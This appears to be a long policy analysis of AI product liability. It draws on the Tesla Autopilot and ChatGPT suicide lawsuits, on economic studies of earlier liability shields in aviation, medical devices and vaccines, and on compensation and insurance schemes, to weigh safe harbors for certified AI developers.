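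Tesla offered its own tests, in which its expert ran a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo at targets to show that no car of that year could have avoided the crash. Bloom excluded the tests run in daylight, at 25 miles per hour, against the rear of a target in the same lane, because the conditions were too different from those of the crash. She allowed the tests at night and at about 60 miles per hour against the side of a vehicle.

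Tests that recreate an accident must resemble its conditions to be admitted as evidence, so a court could exclude a demonstration that a chatbot handles short prompts safely if the victim had talked to it for months. This requirement doesn't apply to a developer's original pre-release tests, which the developer could still offer to show how much care it had taken.

Two rulings in July dealt with evidence of other accidents. The first let the jury hear about only three earlier Autopilot crashes (Midpage, 2025). In the second, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), Bloom excluded the NTSB's board reports because a federal statute bars them from all civil suits. But she admitted 211 accident reports from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to show that Tesla had notice of a danger. The NTSB statute is an interesting model for AI because it keeps an official investigation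 separate from the lawsuit without giving the manufacturer immunity, and plaintiffs can still prove the same facts in other ways.

In August 2025 the jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive award, more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, depends on a claim about what the company knew and ignored. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026).

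Tesla has appealed. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups argue that the missing safeguards, such as cameras that watch the driver, were not industry custom in 2019. *The T.J. Hooper* is a good answer to that argument for ordinary liability. The groups' stronger argument is that Florida courts rarely allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that met industry standards. They also contend that state law caps the punitive award at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or about $127.7 million.

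Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, has sided with Tesla in the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending, and the latest update it lists is its own July brief. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December.

### The chatbot suits

No court appears to have made a finding about a chatbot's safety testing. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, could have led to one. In 2025, the judge was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so she assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true and weighed no evidence. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* therefore overstates her ruling when it credits the litigation with establishing that chatbot apps can be products.

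The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury saw how Character Technologies had tested its chatbot. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

*Raine v. OpenAI* involves testing more directly. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, and died by suicide the following April, aged 16. His parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025. Their *Complaint* has seven counts, including design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to one week to launch it before a Google event in May 2024, and that its moderation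 system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but nobody intervened.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it argued that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

The allegation about testing matters more for negligence than for strict liability. On negligence, the jury would ask whether a reasonable company would have tested for longer. On strict liability, the Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The amount of testing matters little under that standard.

 

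California has a second test for design defects, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A developer that had tested very little would have trouble proving that.

The Raines would also have to show that more testing would have made a difference. More weeks of the same short tests might have missed a failure that developed over months of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. The family can use that statement, but OpenAI made it after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove what the company knew when it released the model.

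In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge settle disputes over OpenAI's testing records for all the plaintiffs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' motion, which covered eight of the cases. Of those eight, five involved deaths, and four included claims that OpenAI was negligent because it had broken a statute.

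A related federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is proceeding separately. On April 13, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it in favor of the state cases, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. That ruling was procedural. None of these suits appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly claim deception, so they can use testing to compare what OpenAI told the public about safety with what it knew. A state can usually win such a case without proving that a missing test caused a particular injury.

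According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers. The complaints also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and they quote its admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

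The eight states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that it has built age-specific protections and will keep strengthening them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida, which sued in June, has gone further, asking the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

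These are all still allegations. Lau and colleagues also mention a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If those warnings exist in writing, the states can demand them in discovery, and a court could then judge whether the report was right.

### Whether liability discourages testing

The argument that lawsuits discourage testing is strongest where victims of an untested model would struggle to prove their case. Suppose victims would recover only one time in five if the developer skipped the $2 million test. The developer's expected damages would then be a fifth of the $10 million in expected harm, or $2 million. The test halves the expected harm to $5 million, but if its records raise the victims' chance of recovery to one in two, expected damages rise to $2.5 million. The developer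 would have paid $2 million for a test that prevented $5 million of expected harm but raised its own expected liability by $500,000.

The result depends on testing records mostly helping plaintiffs. If a developer tests well and fixes what it finds, the records may help its defense instead. A legislature could remedy the problem by protecting the records, or courts could do so by making it easier for plaintiffs to win against a developer that never tested.

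In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker against asbestos manufacturers, holding that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and must test it. A developer therefore can't escape ordinary liability simply by not testing. But punitive damages often depend on what the company actually knew, so a developer that expects a problem to be too expensive to fix has some reason not to confirm it.

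The clearest evidence of a chilling effect is that companies write less down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on interviews with people who handle data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing full reports or recommendations, for fear that plaintiffs would use them. The breached companies still investigated, but they learned less as a result. AI developers could react similarly by moving discussions of alarming results into meetings with lawyers.

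There is much less evidence that developers test less because of lawsuits. The business groups supporting Tesla predict that the verdict will deter new safety features, but they offer no measurements and don't discuss testing programs. In *Raine* and the *New York Times* report, the alleged reason for weak testing is pressure to release models quickly. In September 2026, when OpenAI already faced many suits, AI companies also disclosed several incidents involving their agents. The states then used OpenAI's admissions against it, which may make the next company less willing to disclose incidents.

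### Published frameworks as a yardstick

Frontier developers now publish safety frameworks, partly because state laws require them. A plaintiff can show the jury that a developer broke its own framework, but most courts do not treat breaking an internal rule as negligence in itself, because then the company with the most cautious rules would face the most liability. The framework matters more in a deception case, because a company that publicly promises a test and skips it may have misled its customers.

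If a statute requires a developer to follow its own framework, a developer that breaks the framework also violates the statute. California presumes negligence when a violation causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. But the frameworks required by California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 address catastrophes, so the presumption would not apply in a suit over one teenager's death.

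California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, more closely addresses the kinds of injuries in current lawsuits. Lau and colleagues report that it requires companion chatbot operators to maintain crisis protocols and parental controls and undergo outside child safety audits. A family suing an operator could cite a missed audit as evidence. The operator could cite a clean audit in its defense, though under the usual rule that would not end the case.

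Voluntary commitments may also influence what juries expect. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that commits participating companies to internal controls and independent external auditors. A plaintiff could offer the accord as evidence of what the industry considers prudent.

*Benavides* suggests that a company's own documents can be strong evidence against it. The plaintiffs could cite the limits of Autopilot stated in Tesla's manual and ask why the software did not enforce them. A developer might respond by promising less in its framework, but that would protect it only in part, because a plaintiff can use a stricter framework that a competitor has published and followed to show that better testing was feasible.

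## What earlier liability shields did to safety

Lawsuits may discourage some testing, but shielding developers from them could discourage other precautions. A developer that keeps its protection by meeting a fixed standard has no legal reason to exceed it. Congress and the courts have shielded aircraft makers, implant suppliers, military doctors and medical device companies from some lawsuits, and economists have studied the effects.

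### The compliance ceiling

Suppose a developer whose model has passed certification could spend $15 million on a further safeguard that would cut the chance of a $10 billion judgment from 0.5% to 0.3%. If people can sue, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected liability from $50 million to $30 million. The $20 million saving exceeds the safeguard's cost, so the developer buys it. If the certificate defeats every suit, the safeguard saves the developer nothing, so the developer doesn't buy it. Assuming the judgment would have matched the harm, the developer then saves $15 million while the public loses $20 million of expected protection.

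Partial protection can also remove a developer's financial reason to buy a safeguard. If a certificate made the developer a third less likely to lose in court, the safeguard would save it about $13.3 million, less than the safeguard's price. Under a damages cap of $1 billion, the saving would be only $2 million. The cap would have to be at least $7.5 billion for the developer to break even.

The argument holds only if the standard doesn't already require the safeguard and the developer could pay the judgment. A company worth $5 billion would save at most $10 million by buying the safeguard, so it might skip it even without a shield. Liability must also be the deciding reason, and a developer might buy the safeguard anyway to keep its customers or satisfy a regulator.

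A liability shield gives companies below its safety standard a reason to reach it, but it can also make companies above the standard less careful. The overall effect on safety depends on how high the standard is and how many companies start out below it. In its objections to SB 813, the California Senate Judiciary Committee raised the concern that companies above the standard would become less careful, but arithmetic can't show how large this problem is in practice.

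### Light aircraft

Before 1994, a company that made small planes could be sued over any plane it had ever built, and Cessna had been building them since 1927. The General Aviation Revitalization Act barred most product liability claims over aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft were 18 years old. For a replacement part, the 18 years start when it is installed.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes on either side of the 18-year line, before and after the Act. When owners lost the right to sue the manufacturer, the yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%. Planes that turned 18 after the Act showed almost the same decline. The economists also reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987 and found no effect, which suggests that the Act caused the decline.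 In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok summarizes the published version and puts the decline at 13.6%.

Pilots and owners apparently became more careful once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. They filed more flight plans, wore seat belts more often and flew less at night. They also flew somewhat less and retired some old planes, so flying did not necessarily become 11% safer per hour.

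But the compliance ceiling concerns manufacturers, and this study can't show how the Act affected them. They had designed the planes it shielded at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. They also remained liable for every new plane until it was 18 years old, so they still had most of their reason to design it well.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) offers a different argument for limiting liability. Aircraft manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which Nelson and Drews blame for a 90% fall in sales of new planes. Pilots kept flying old ones, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% over the next two decades. High interest rates probably hurt sales too, but the mechanism is plausible. A shield can save lives if liability would otherwise keep safer products off the market.

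AI companies, however, replace their models quickly and have kept releasing new ones despite the lawsuits. A lawyer who uses a chatbot can respond to a shield by checking the chatbot's citations more carefully, but the victim of a cyberattack planned with a chatbot's help usually has no comparable precaution.

### Implant materials

After a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers faced liability far out of proportion to their profits from implants, and many stopped selling to implant makers. Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Under the act, an implant's manufacturer remains liable, but a supplier can get out of most suits over the implant unless it also made or sold the implant or its material did not meet the agreed specifications.

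Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that the surge in suppliers' liability risk caused a large drop in implant innovation but did not significantly reduce suppliers' own polymer patenting. This is good evidence of the problem Congress was trying to solve. It offers little evidence about the compliance ceiling, because the study estimates the effect of the rise in risk rather than of the later shield, and counts innovations rather than injuries.

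In AI, the closest counterpart to DuPont would be a chipmaker or cloud company whose products end up in a dangerous system that someone else designed. A frontier developer trains the model, chooses its safeguards and decides when to release it. The implant example therefore does little to justify shielding the developer.

### Doctors

For decades, active-duty service members could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their family members could, and anyone could sue over treatment in a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, estimated the effect of immunity using these differences and the closures of hospitals on military bases, which changed where patients went. They found that immunity reduced inpatient spending by 5% without measurably harming patients. Much of the reduction seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to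 an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*.

Frakes and Gruber's study is the clearest evidence against the idea that immunity always makes people less safe. They call their evidence suggestive, and their measures could have missed a small rise in rare injuries. Doctors also didn't have to meet any standard to keep their immunity.

Immunity led doctors to save money by testing less. Many of the tests they skipped were probably unnecessary, but the result is still awkward for supporters of an AI safe harbor, because a legislature that offers one usually wants developers to test more.

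In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and asked how each would have ended if the law had protected doctors who followed designated treatment guidelines. KevinMD (2014) reports that this shield would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in only 3 of 970 claims, and against the doctor in 14. Becker's ASC's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability* puts the share that would have changed in the doctor's favor at 1%.

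The possible benefit to patients was larger, because 41 of them might have avoided injury if their doctors had followed the guidelines. These doctors were working below the standard, and a shield could also help in such cases under the ceiling argument. But the study was hypothetical, and a safe harbor would have prevented those injuries only if it had persuaded the doctors to follow the guidelines.

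Malpractice safe harbors for doctors who follow clinical guidelines seem to have had little effect in the states that tried them, partly because few malpractice suits concern care that a guideline covers. The tests that earn an AI developer protection could likewise fail to cover the harms people sue over. A certificate based on tests for weapons risks, for example, would be little evidence of how well a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager, so a legislature should not let it defeat a claim by the teenager's family.

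### Medical devices

Medical devices are a closer precedent for certified AI, because a manufacturer that passes a demanding federal review gains protection from many lawsuits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires premarket approval, normally with clinical trials, for new devices in its highest-risk class, such as implanted pacemakers. Most moderate-risk devices get a lighter review, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

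In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed suits over a device that had passed only the lighter review, reasoning that the FDA had not required the device to take any particular form. Full approval, by contrast, fixes a device's design, manufacturing and label. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that a state cannot add to those requirements by making the manufacturer pay damages for an approved design or warning.

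Patients can still bring a "parallel" claim under state law if the manufacturer violated the FDA's requirements. But Horvath explains in *Medical Device Dangers* that federal appeals courts disagree about how broad this exception is. In some parts of the country, almost no suit over a fully approved device survives.

#### What recalls can show

Recall counts alone can't show whether full approval makes medical devices safer, because far more devices are lightly reviewed than fully approved. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* reports that 71% of the 113 high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved lightly reviewed devices and 19% involved fully approved ones.

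Dubin, Simon and colleagues corrected for this in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021) by following 28,556 devices and allowing for how long each had been on the market. The recall rate was 2.7 times as high for fully approved devices, and their rate of the most serious recalls was 7.3 times as high. The comparison can't separate the legal shield's effect on manufacturers' care from the danger of the devices themselves, because the FDA reserves full approval for the most dangerous devices and often watches them more closely afterward.

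#### Changes in liability

After *Riegel* protected medical device manufacturers from some liability, approvals rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones, according to *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020). Manufacturers apparently responded to the protection, but that doesn't prove that patients were worse off, since some of the additional devices may have saved lives.

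Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied 45 large medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation over a type of device, the companies being sued became about 40% less likely to apply to market a new device of that type. The devices they did introduce appeared safer, because deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of reported problems. But Galasso and Luo could not calculate injury rates, because they did not know how often doctors used each device. The companies also filed more safety-related patents during the litigation.

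The same study found that public reports of device problems made lawsuits more likely, while the 5.8 million reports that the FDA collected between 1999 and 2019 but kept out of its public database did not. This supports the worry that AI developers who publish incidents will face more lawsuits. It doesn't show that secrecy is better for patients, who lose the warning when reports are hidden.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes closest to testing the compliance ceiling. In the 1990s, the makers of many lightly reviewed devices could use compliance with FDA rules as a defense in court. The FDA then moved some established types of device into its lowest risk class. The makers of those devices no longer needed clearance, but they lost the defense.

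After the FDA deregulated these devices and their makers lost the compliance defense, reported hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% compared with similar devices, and the chance of a safety-related patent in a given year roughly doubled. Injuries should have risen if FDA review had been the main thing keeping the devices safe. The gains came mostly from large companies, which cannot easily escape a big judgment through bankruptcy. In 2015, the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had no compliance defense to lose, and safety did not improve. Both results suggest that exposure to lawsuits caused the earlier gains.

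Rogers also examined devices that the FDA moved from its highest risk class to the middle one, where makers kept their legal protection. Serious injuries did not fall consistently, and hospitalizations may have risen.

These results support the ceiling argument, but they have important limits. Deregulation also brought in new competitors, which could have affected safety in other ways, and Rogers could check the injury counts against actual use for only 15 of the deregulated types. The products were also familiar, such as ventilator tubing. Rogers estimates that this kind of deregulation improves safety only for device types that have been on the market for more than about 63 years. No AI model has been on the market nearly that long, so the study supports keeping liability alongside safety tests, but not replacing the tests with liability.

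### Why the ceiling is lower for AI

The aircraft and military hospital studies show that removing liability doesn't always make people less safe, especially if they can protect themselves or if fear of lawsuits leads to wasteful precautions. The device studies show that large manufacturers can take more care when compliance no longer shields them from liability. Frontier developers are more like those manufacturers than like pilots or army doctors, because they control the design and are large enough for the threat of damages to matter. The ceiling argument therefore probably applies to them, though nobody has measured how strongly.

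AI products also change after they are tested, which makes the ceiling more serious. Device makers already take advantage of such changes, because *Riegel* protects modified versions of an approved device as well as the original. Horvath counts 1,400 original approvals up to July 2025 but 53,165 approved supplements, most of them for modifications. Fewer than 1% of the supplements took the route that routinely requires substantial clinical data.

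One result was the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic stopped selling it in 2007 because it could fracture. By then, doctors had implanted more than 268,000 worldwide. Dubin and colleagues cite it as a recall caused by a change that the FDA had approved through a supplement. In *Bryant v. Medtronic* (2010), a federal appeals court held that federal law barred the patients' claims, even though the design was no longer the one the FDA had originally tested.

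An AI certificate could become outdated even faster. A developer can retrain a model, change its system prompt or connect it to new tools at any time, while replacing a pacemaker requires surgery. The test can also become outdated when the model stays the same, because people keep inventing new ways around its safeguards, whereas the human heart that a pacemaker works in changes little from year to year. A certificate issued in January may cover none of the attacks that people discover by June. If it still protects the developer from lawsuits then, the developer has no liability reason to respond to those attacks.

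### Raising the ceiling

An expiry date is the simplest remedy, but a developer could release several updates before even a one-year certificate expired. Protection should also end when the developer makes a significant change, unless someone has tested the new version. *Trading Safety for Innovation and Access* (Horvath, 2017) found that devices modified often and rapidly through certain supplements were among the most likely to fail. The article proposes limiting how many significant modifications a manufacturer can make before a full safety assessment, and requiring a waiting period between modifications.

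The limit would suit AI better than the waiting period, which could delay an urgent fix. A statute could let a developer install a security fix immediately and test it within a few weeks. Frequent certification would still be expensive, and a certificate that expires soon gives developers reason to exceed the current standard only if they expect the next one to be stricter.

A duty to update safeguards would partly cover the period between certificates. Ohio gives businesses a year to adapt when a cybersecurity framework changes, but an AI developer might need to respond to a new attack within days. The RISE Act would require developers to issue new documents within 30 days, but not to make the product safer. An AI statute would have to require changes to the safeguards, and the standard-setter would have to keep its standards current.

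If the standard-setter falls behind, the legislature could require developers to adopt any reasonable new safeguard without waiting for an official update. Meeting the official standard would then no longer be enough, but the uncertainty that developers wanted to escape would return, because a court would again have to decide what was reasonable.

The standard could also start out above common practice. Unlike a rule that requires only what most competitors do, a certificate that required the $15 million safeguard would get the developer in the example above to buy it, if the protection was worth more than the total cost of qualifying. Legislators could base the standard on the best safeguards that any frontier developer has shown to work, much as Judge Hand expected tugboat owners to carry radios before most of them did. A developer might then avoid publicizing a strict safeguard for fear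 of being required to keep it forever, so the standard-setter would need its own technical staff and could not rely only on what companies publish.

Finally, a developer should lose protection for faults it knows about and fails to fix. The SAFETY Act lacks this rule. In the $15 million example, a developer that knew of the weakness would again face the full $10 billion judgment if it didn't add the safeguard, so it would have a reason to pay for it. The loss of protection could apply only to injuries from that fault, so that leaving a small defect unfixed would not expose the developer to every possible claim.

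On its own, this rule would reward developers for not looking for problems. The statute should therefore require them to monitor their models, and treat them as knowing whatever that monitoring would have revealed. It should also remove protection from a developer that hides what it finds. *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013) is a partial model from medical device law. In that case, a federal appeals court let a patient sue over a device that had full FDA approval, on the claim that Medtronic had failed to tell the FDA about problems it discovered after the device was on the market.

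## Paying injured people when the developer is protected

When a safe harbor stops an injured person from collecting from the developer, the loss may fall on the injured person, the professional or business that used the model, an insurer, or the public, through hospital care and disability benefits. None of the AI bills that would have blocked injury suits set up a compensation fund or required the developer to carry insurance.

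The RISE Act comes closest to choosing who pays. Lummis wants the professional to answer for mistakes, so a careless doctor's malpractice insurer would pay. But the bill has no provision for a patient whose doctor was careful, and that patient would bear the loss. Illinois's SB 3444 also had no provision for uncompensated victims, and few of the attackers or deployers who could still be sued under it could pay for a billion-dollar disaster. The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let deployers raise the same defense as developers, often leaving victims with nobody to sue. The May version protected only developers, which would have shifted losses toward deployers. The final SB 813, Illinois's SB 315, and the Utah and Texas defenses don't affect injury suits.

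Congress has handled this problem more directly in other laws. The SAFETY Act requires sellers to carry insurance up to its liability cap, and three other federal schemes combine protection from lawsuits with a way to pay the injured.

### The vaccine program

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), manufacturers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

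Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. One of eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides the case. The petitioner doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. If the injury appears in an official table and began within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For any other injury, the petitioner needs a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains.

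The program pays for medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, plus $250,000 for a death. It doesn't pay punitive damages. It also pays the petitioner's lawyer, even if the claim fails, as long as it was reasonable. The money comes from a 75-cent tax on each dose, so people who buy vaccines, or their insurers, probably bear much of the cost. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025 and now earns more from interest than from the tax, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026).

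Congress wanted the vaccine injury program to decide petitions within 240 days. Decisions take two to three years on average, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which reviews the medical records. By August 1, 2026, the program had decided 26,670 petitions and rejected 13,360, about half. The share it approves has risen, and in the 2025 fiscal year it found 80% of petitions eligible. But the average award that year was about $138,000, compared with $378,000 over the program's life. KFF attributes the decline to milder injuries, such as shoulder injuries from the injection, which the government added to the program's injury table in 2017.

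About 60% of the compensation awarded by the vaccine injury compensation program comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The program was meant to avoid the expense of litigation, yet lawyers' fees and costs made up 31% of what it paid out in 2025.

### What *Bruesewitz* closed off

A petitioner who is unhappy with the result can reject it and sue the manufacturer, as Hannah Bruesewitz's parents did. Hannah began having seizures within 24 hours of a vaccination in April 1992, when she was six months old, and doctors later diagnosed a lasting seizure disorder and developmental delay. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, lost, and sued in 2005, alleging that Lederle had designed the vaccine defectively.

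The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–2. The Act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared", provided the vaccine came with proper warnings. Justice Scalia reasoned that a different design could always have avoided a side effect, so the word "unavoidable" would have no effect if plaintiffs could challenge the design. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor would have allowed suits where a safer design was feasible without making the vaccine more expensive or less useful.

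People can still sue over a badly made batch. They can also sue over a missing warning, but a manufacturer that followed federal rules and warned the patient or doctor is usually immune unless the plaintiff has clear and convincing evidence of negligence, fraud or other wrongdoing.

An AI law that copied this arrangement would hurt the families now suing over chatbots. Design defects are central to their cases, so if the fund turned them away, they would have little left to take to court. But Scalia had a good argument that Congress could hardly have drawn manufacturers back into the market by taxing their products to pay for compensation while leaving their liability almost unchanged. The AI bills offered developers protection without requiring them to pay into any fund.

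### The countermeasures program

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 protects companies that make or distribute vaccines, drugs and other products for a declared health emergency. People seriously injured by these products can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers COVID-19 vaccines.

Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services decide the claims without a judge or a hearing. A claimant must apply within a year of receiving the product and show that it directly caused a serious injury or death, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. COVID-19 products have no injury table, and showing that an injury began soon after the dose isn't enough to prove causation. The program doesn't pay for lawyers. A rejected claimant can ask the department to reconsider but can't appeal to a court, and in most cases can't sue the manufacturer.

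The vaccine program's figures in the table below run to August 1, 2026. The countermeasures program's figures run to June 1 and come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), except for the average payment, which comes from KFF's slightly earlier count of 81 payments totaling just over $13 million.

| | Vaccine program | Countermeasures program |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
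| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 149 (1.9%) |
| Awards paid | 13,283 | 90 |
| Average award | about $378,000 | about $160,000 |
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Annual federal budget |

Even the $160,000 is misleading, because three awards account for about three-quarters of the total. KFF found that 74% of the payments were under $10,000. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 for a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

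The two programs cover different products and injuries, so the gap in success rates doesn't prove that the second one wrongly rejects people. But 73% of its refusals were because the claimant had missed the one-year deadline or not submitted the required medical records, not because of a finding about whether the product caused the injury. People with a lawyer would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

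Congress also designed the program for smaller emergencies. GAO counted 491 claims in the program's first decade and 13,333 in response to the pandemic. In June 2026, nearly half of all claims ever filed, 6,756, were still pending. A fund for a product with hundreds of millions of users could face a similar surge after one bad update.

### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the operator of a nuclear plant responsible for all damage to the public from an accident, even if a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defenses. In return, the Act limits what the industry has to pay.

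The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of compensation for nuclear accidents. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion for an accident. Above that limit, Congress decides whether to provide more.

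Payment can start quickly. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and they later covered lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Claims and legal costs totaled about $71 million. Claims go through insurers and courts, and neither the commission nor the Congressional Research Service reports how often they are refused.

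No American accident has reached the second layer. If one did, victims could wait almost seven years for the full amount, because each reactor owes at most $24.7 million a year. The limit could also be too low. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while a similar accident involving three American reactors would have a limit of $47.8 billion.

The second layer also gives operators a reason to care how well other plants are run, because each could owe $158 million for an accident at somebody else's plant.

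### Insurers and AI

Until recently, ordinary business insurance probably covered many injuries caused by AI without mentioning AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. For example, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025), a general liability policy might pay if an AI agent built into a physical product hurts someone, and a technology errors policy might pay if a carelessly built agent gives out wrong information. When a policy's wording is unclear, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

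Insurers are now writing clearer policies, often to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office supplies insurers with standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The definition covers any trained model that can create "content or responses", as quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by the agents' association Big I. An insurer could argue that this includes software that only produces a risk score. The insurer Berkley has its own exclusion, which it calls "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

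Nobody knows yet how many policies will carry these exclusions. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that this would not be clear until policies came up for renewal, although Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt the exclusions rapidly. Some insurers sell explicit AI coverage, but the law firm Fenwick finds exclusions more common.

These exclusions could make a developer's safe harbor much worse for victims. Suppose a statute shields the developer of a certified chatbot, and a gym uses the chatbot to write exercise plans. A member follows a dangerous plan and has a heart attack. The member can sue only the gym, and the gym's liability policy excludes injuries from generative AI. If the gym is a small business, the member may collect very little even after winning.

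A safe harbor would remove little insurance coverage for catastrophes, because little existed. Trout considers it nearly certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. These exclusions overlap heavily with the disasters in SB 3444.

### Proposals for AI

Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the question, has written the most detailed proposals. Trout's 2025 article proposes requiring a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of liability insurance for specific catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude weapons or infrastructure failures, and developers could not use their own insurance subsidiaries to meet the requirement.

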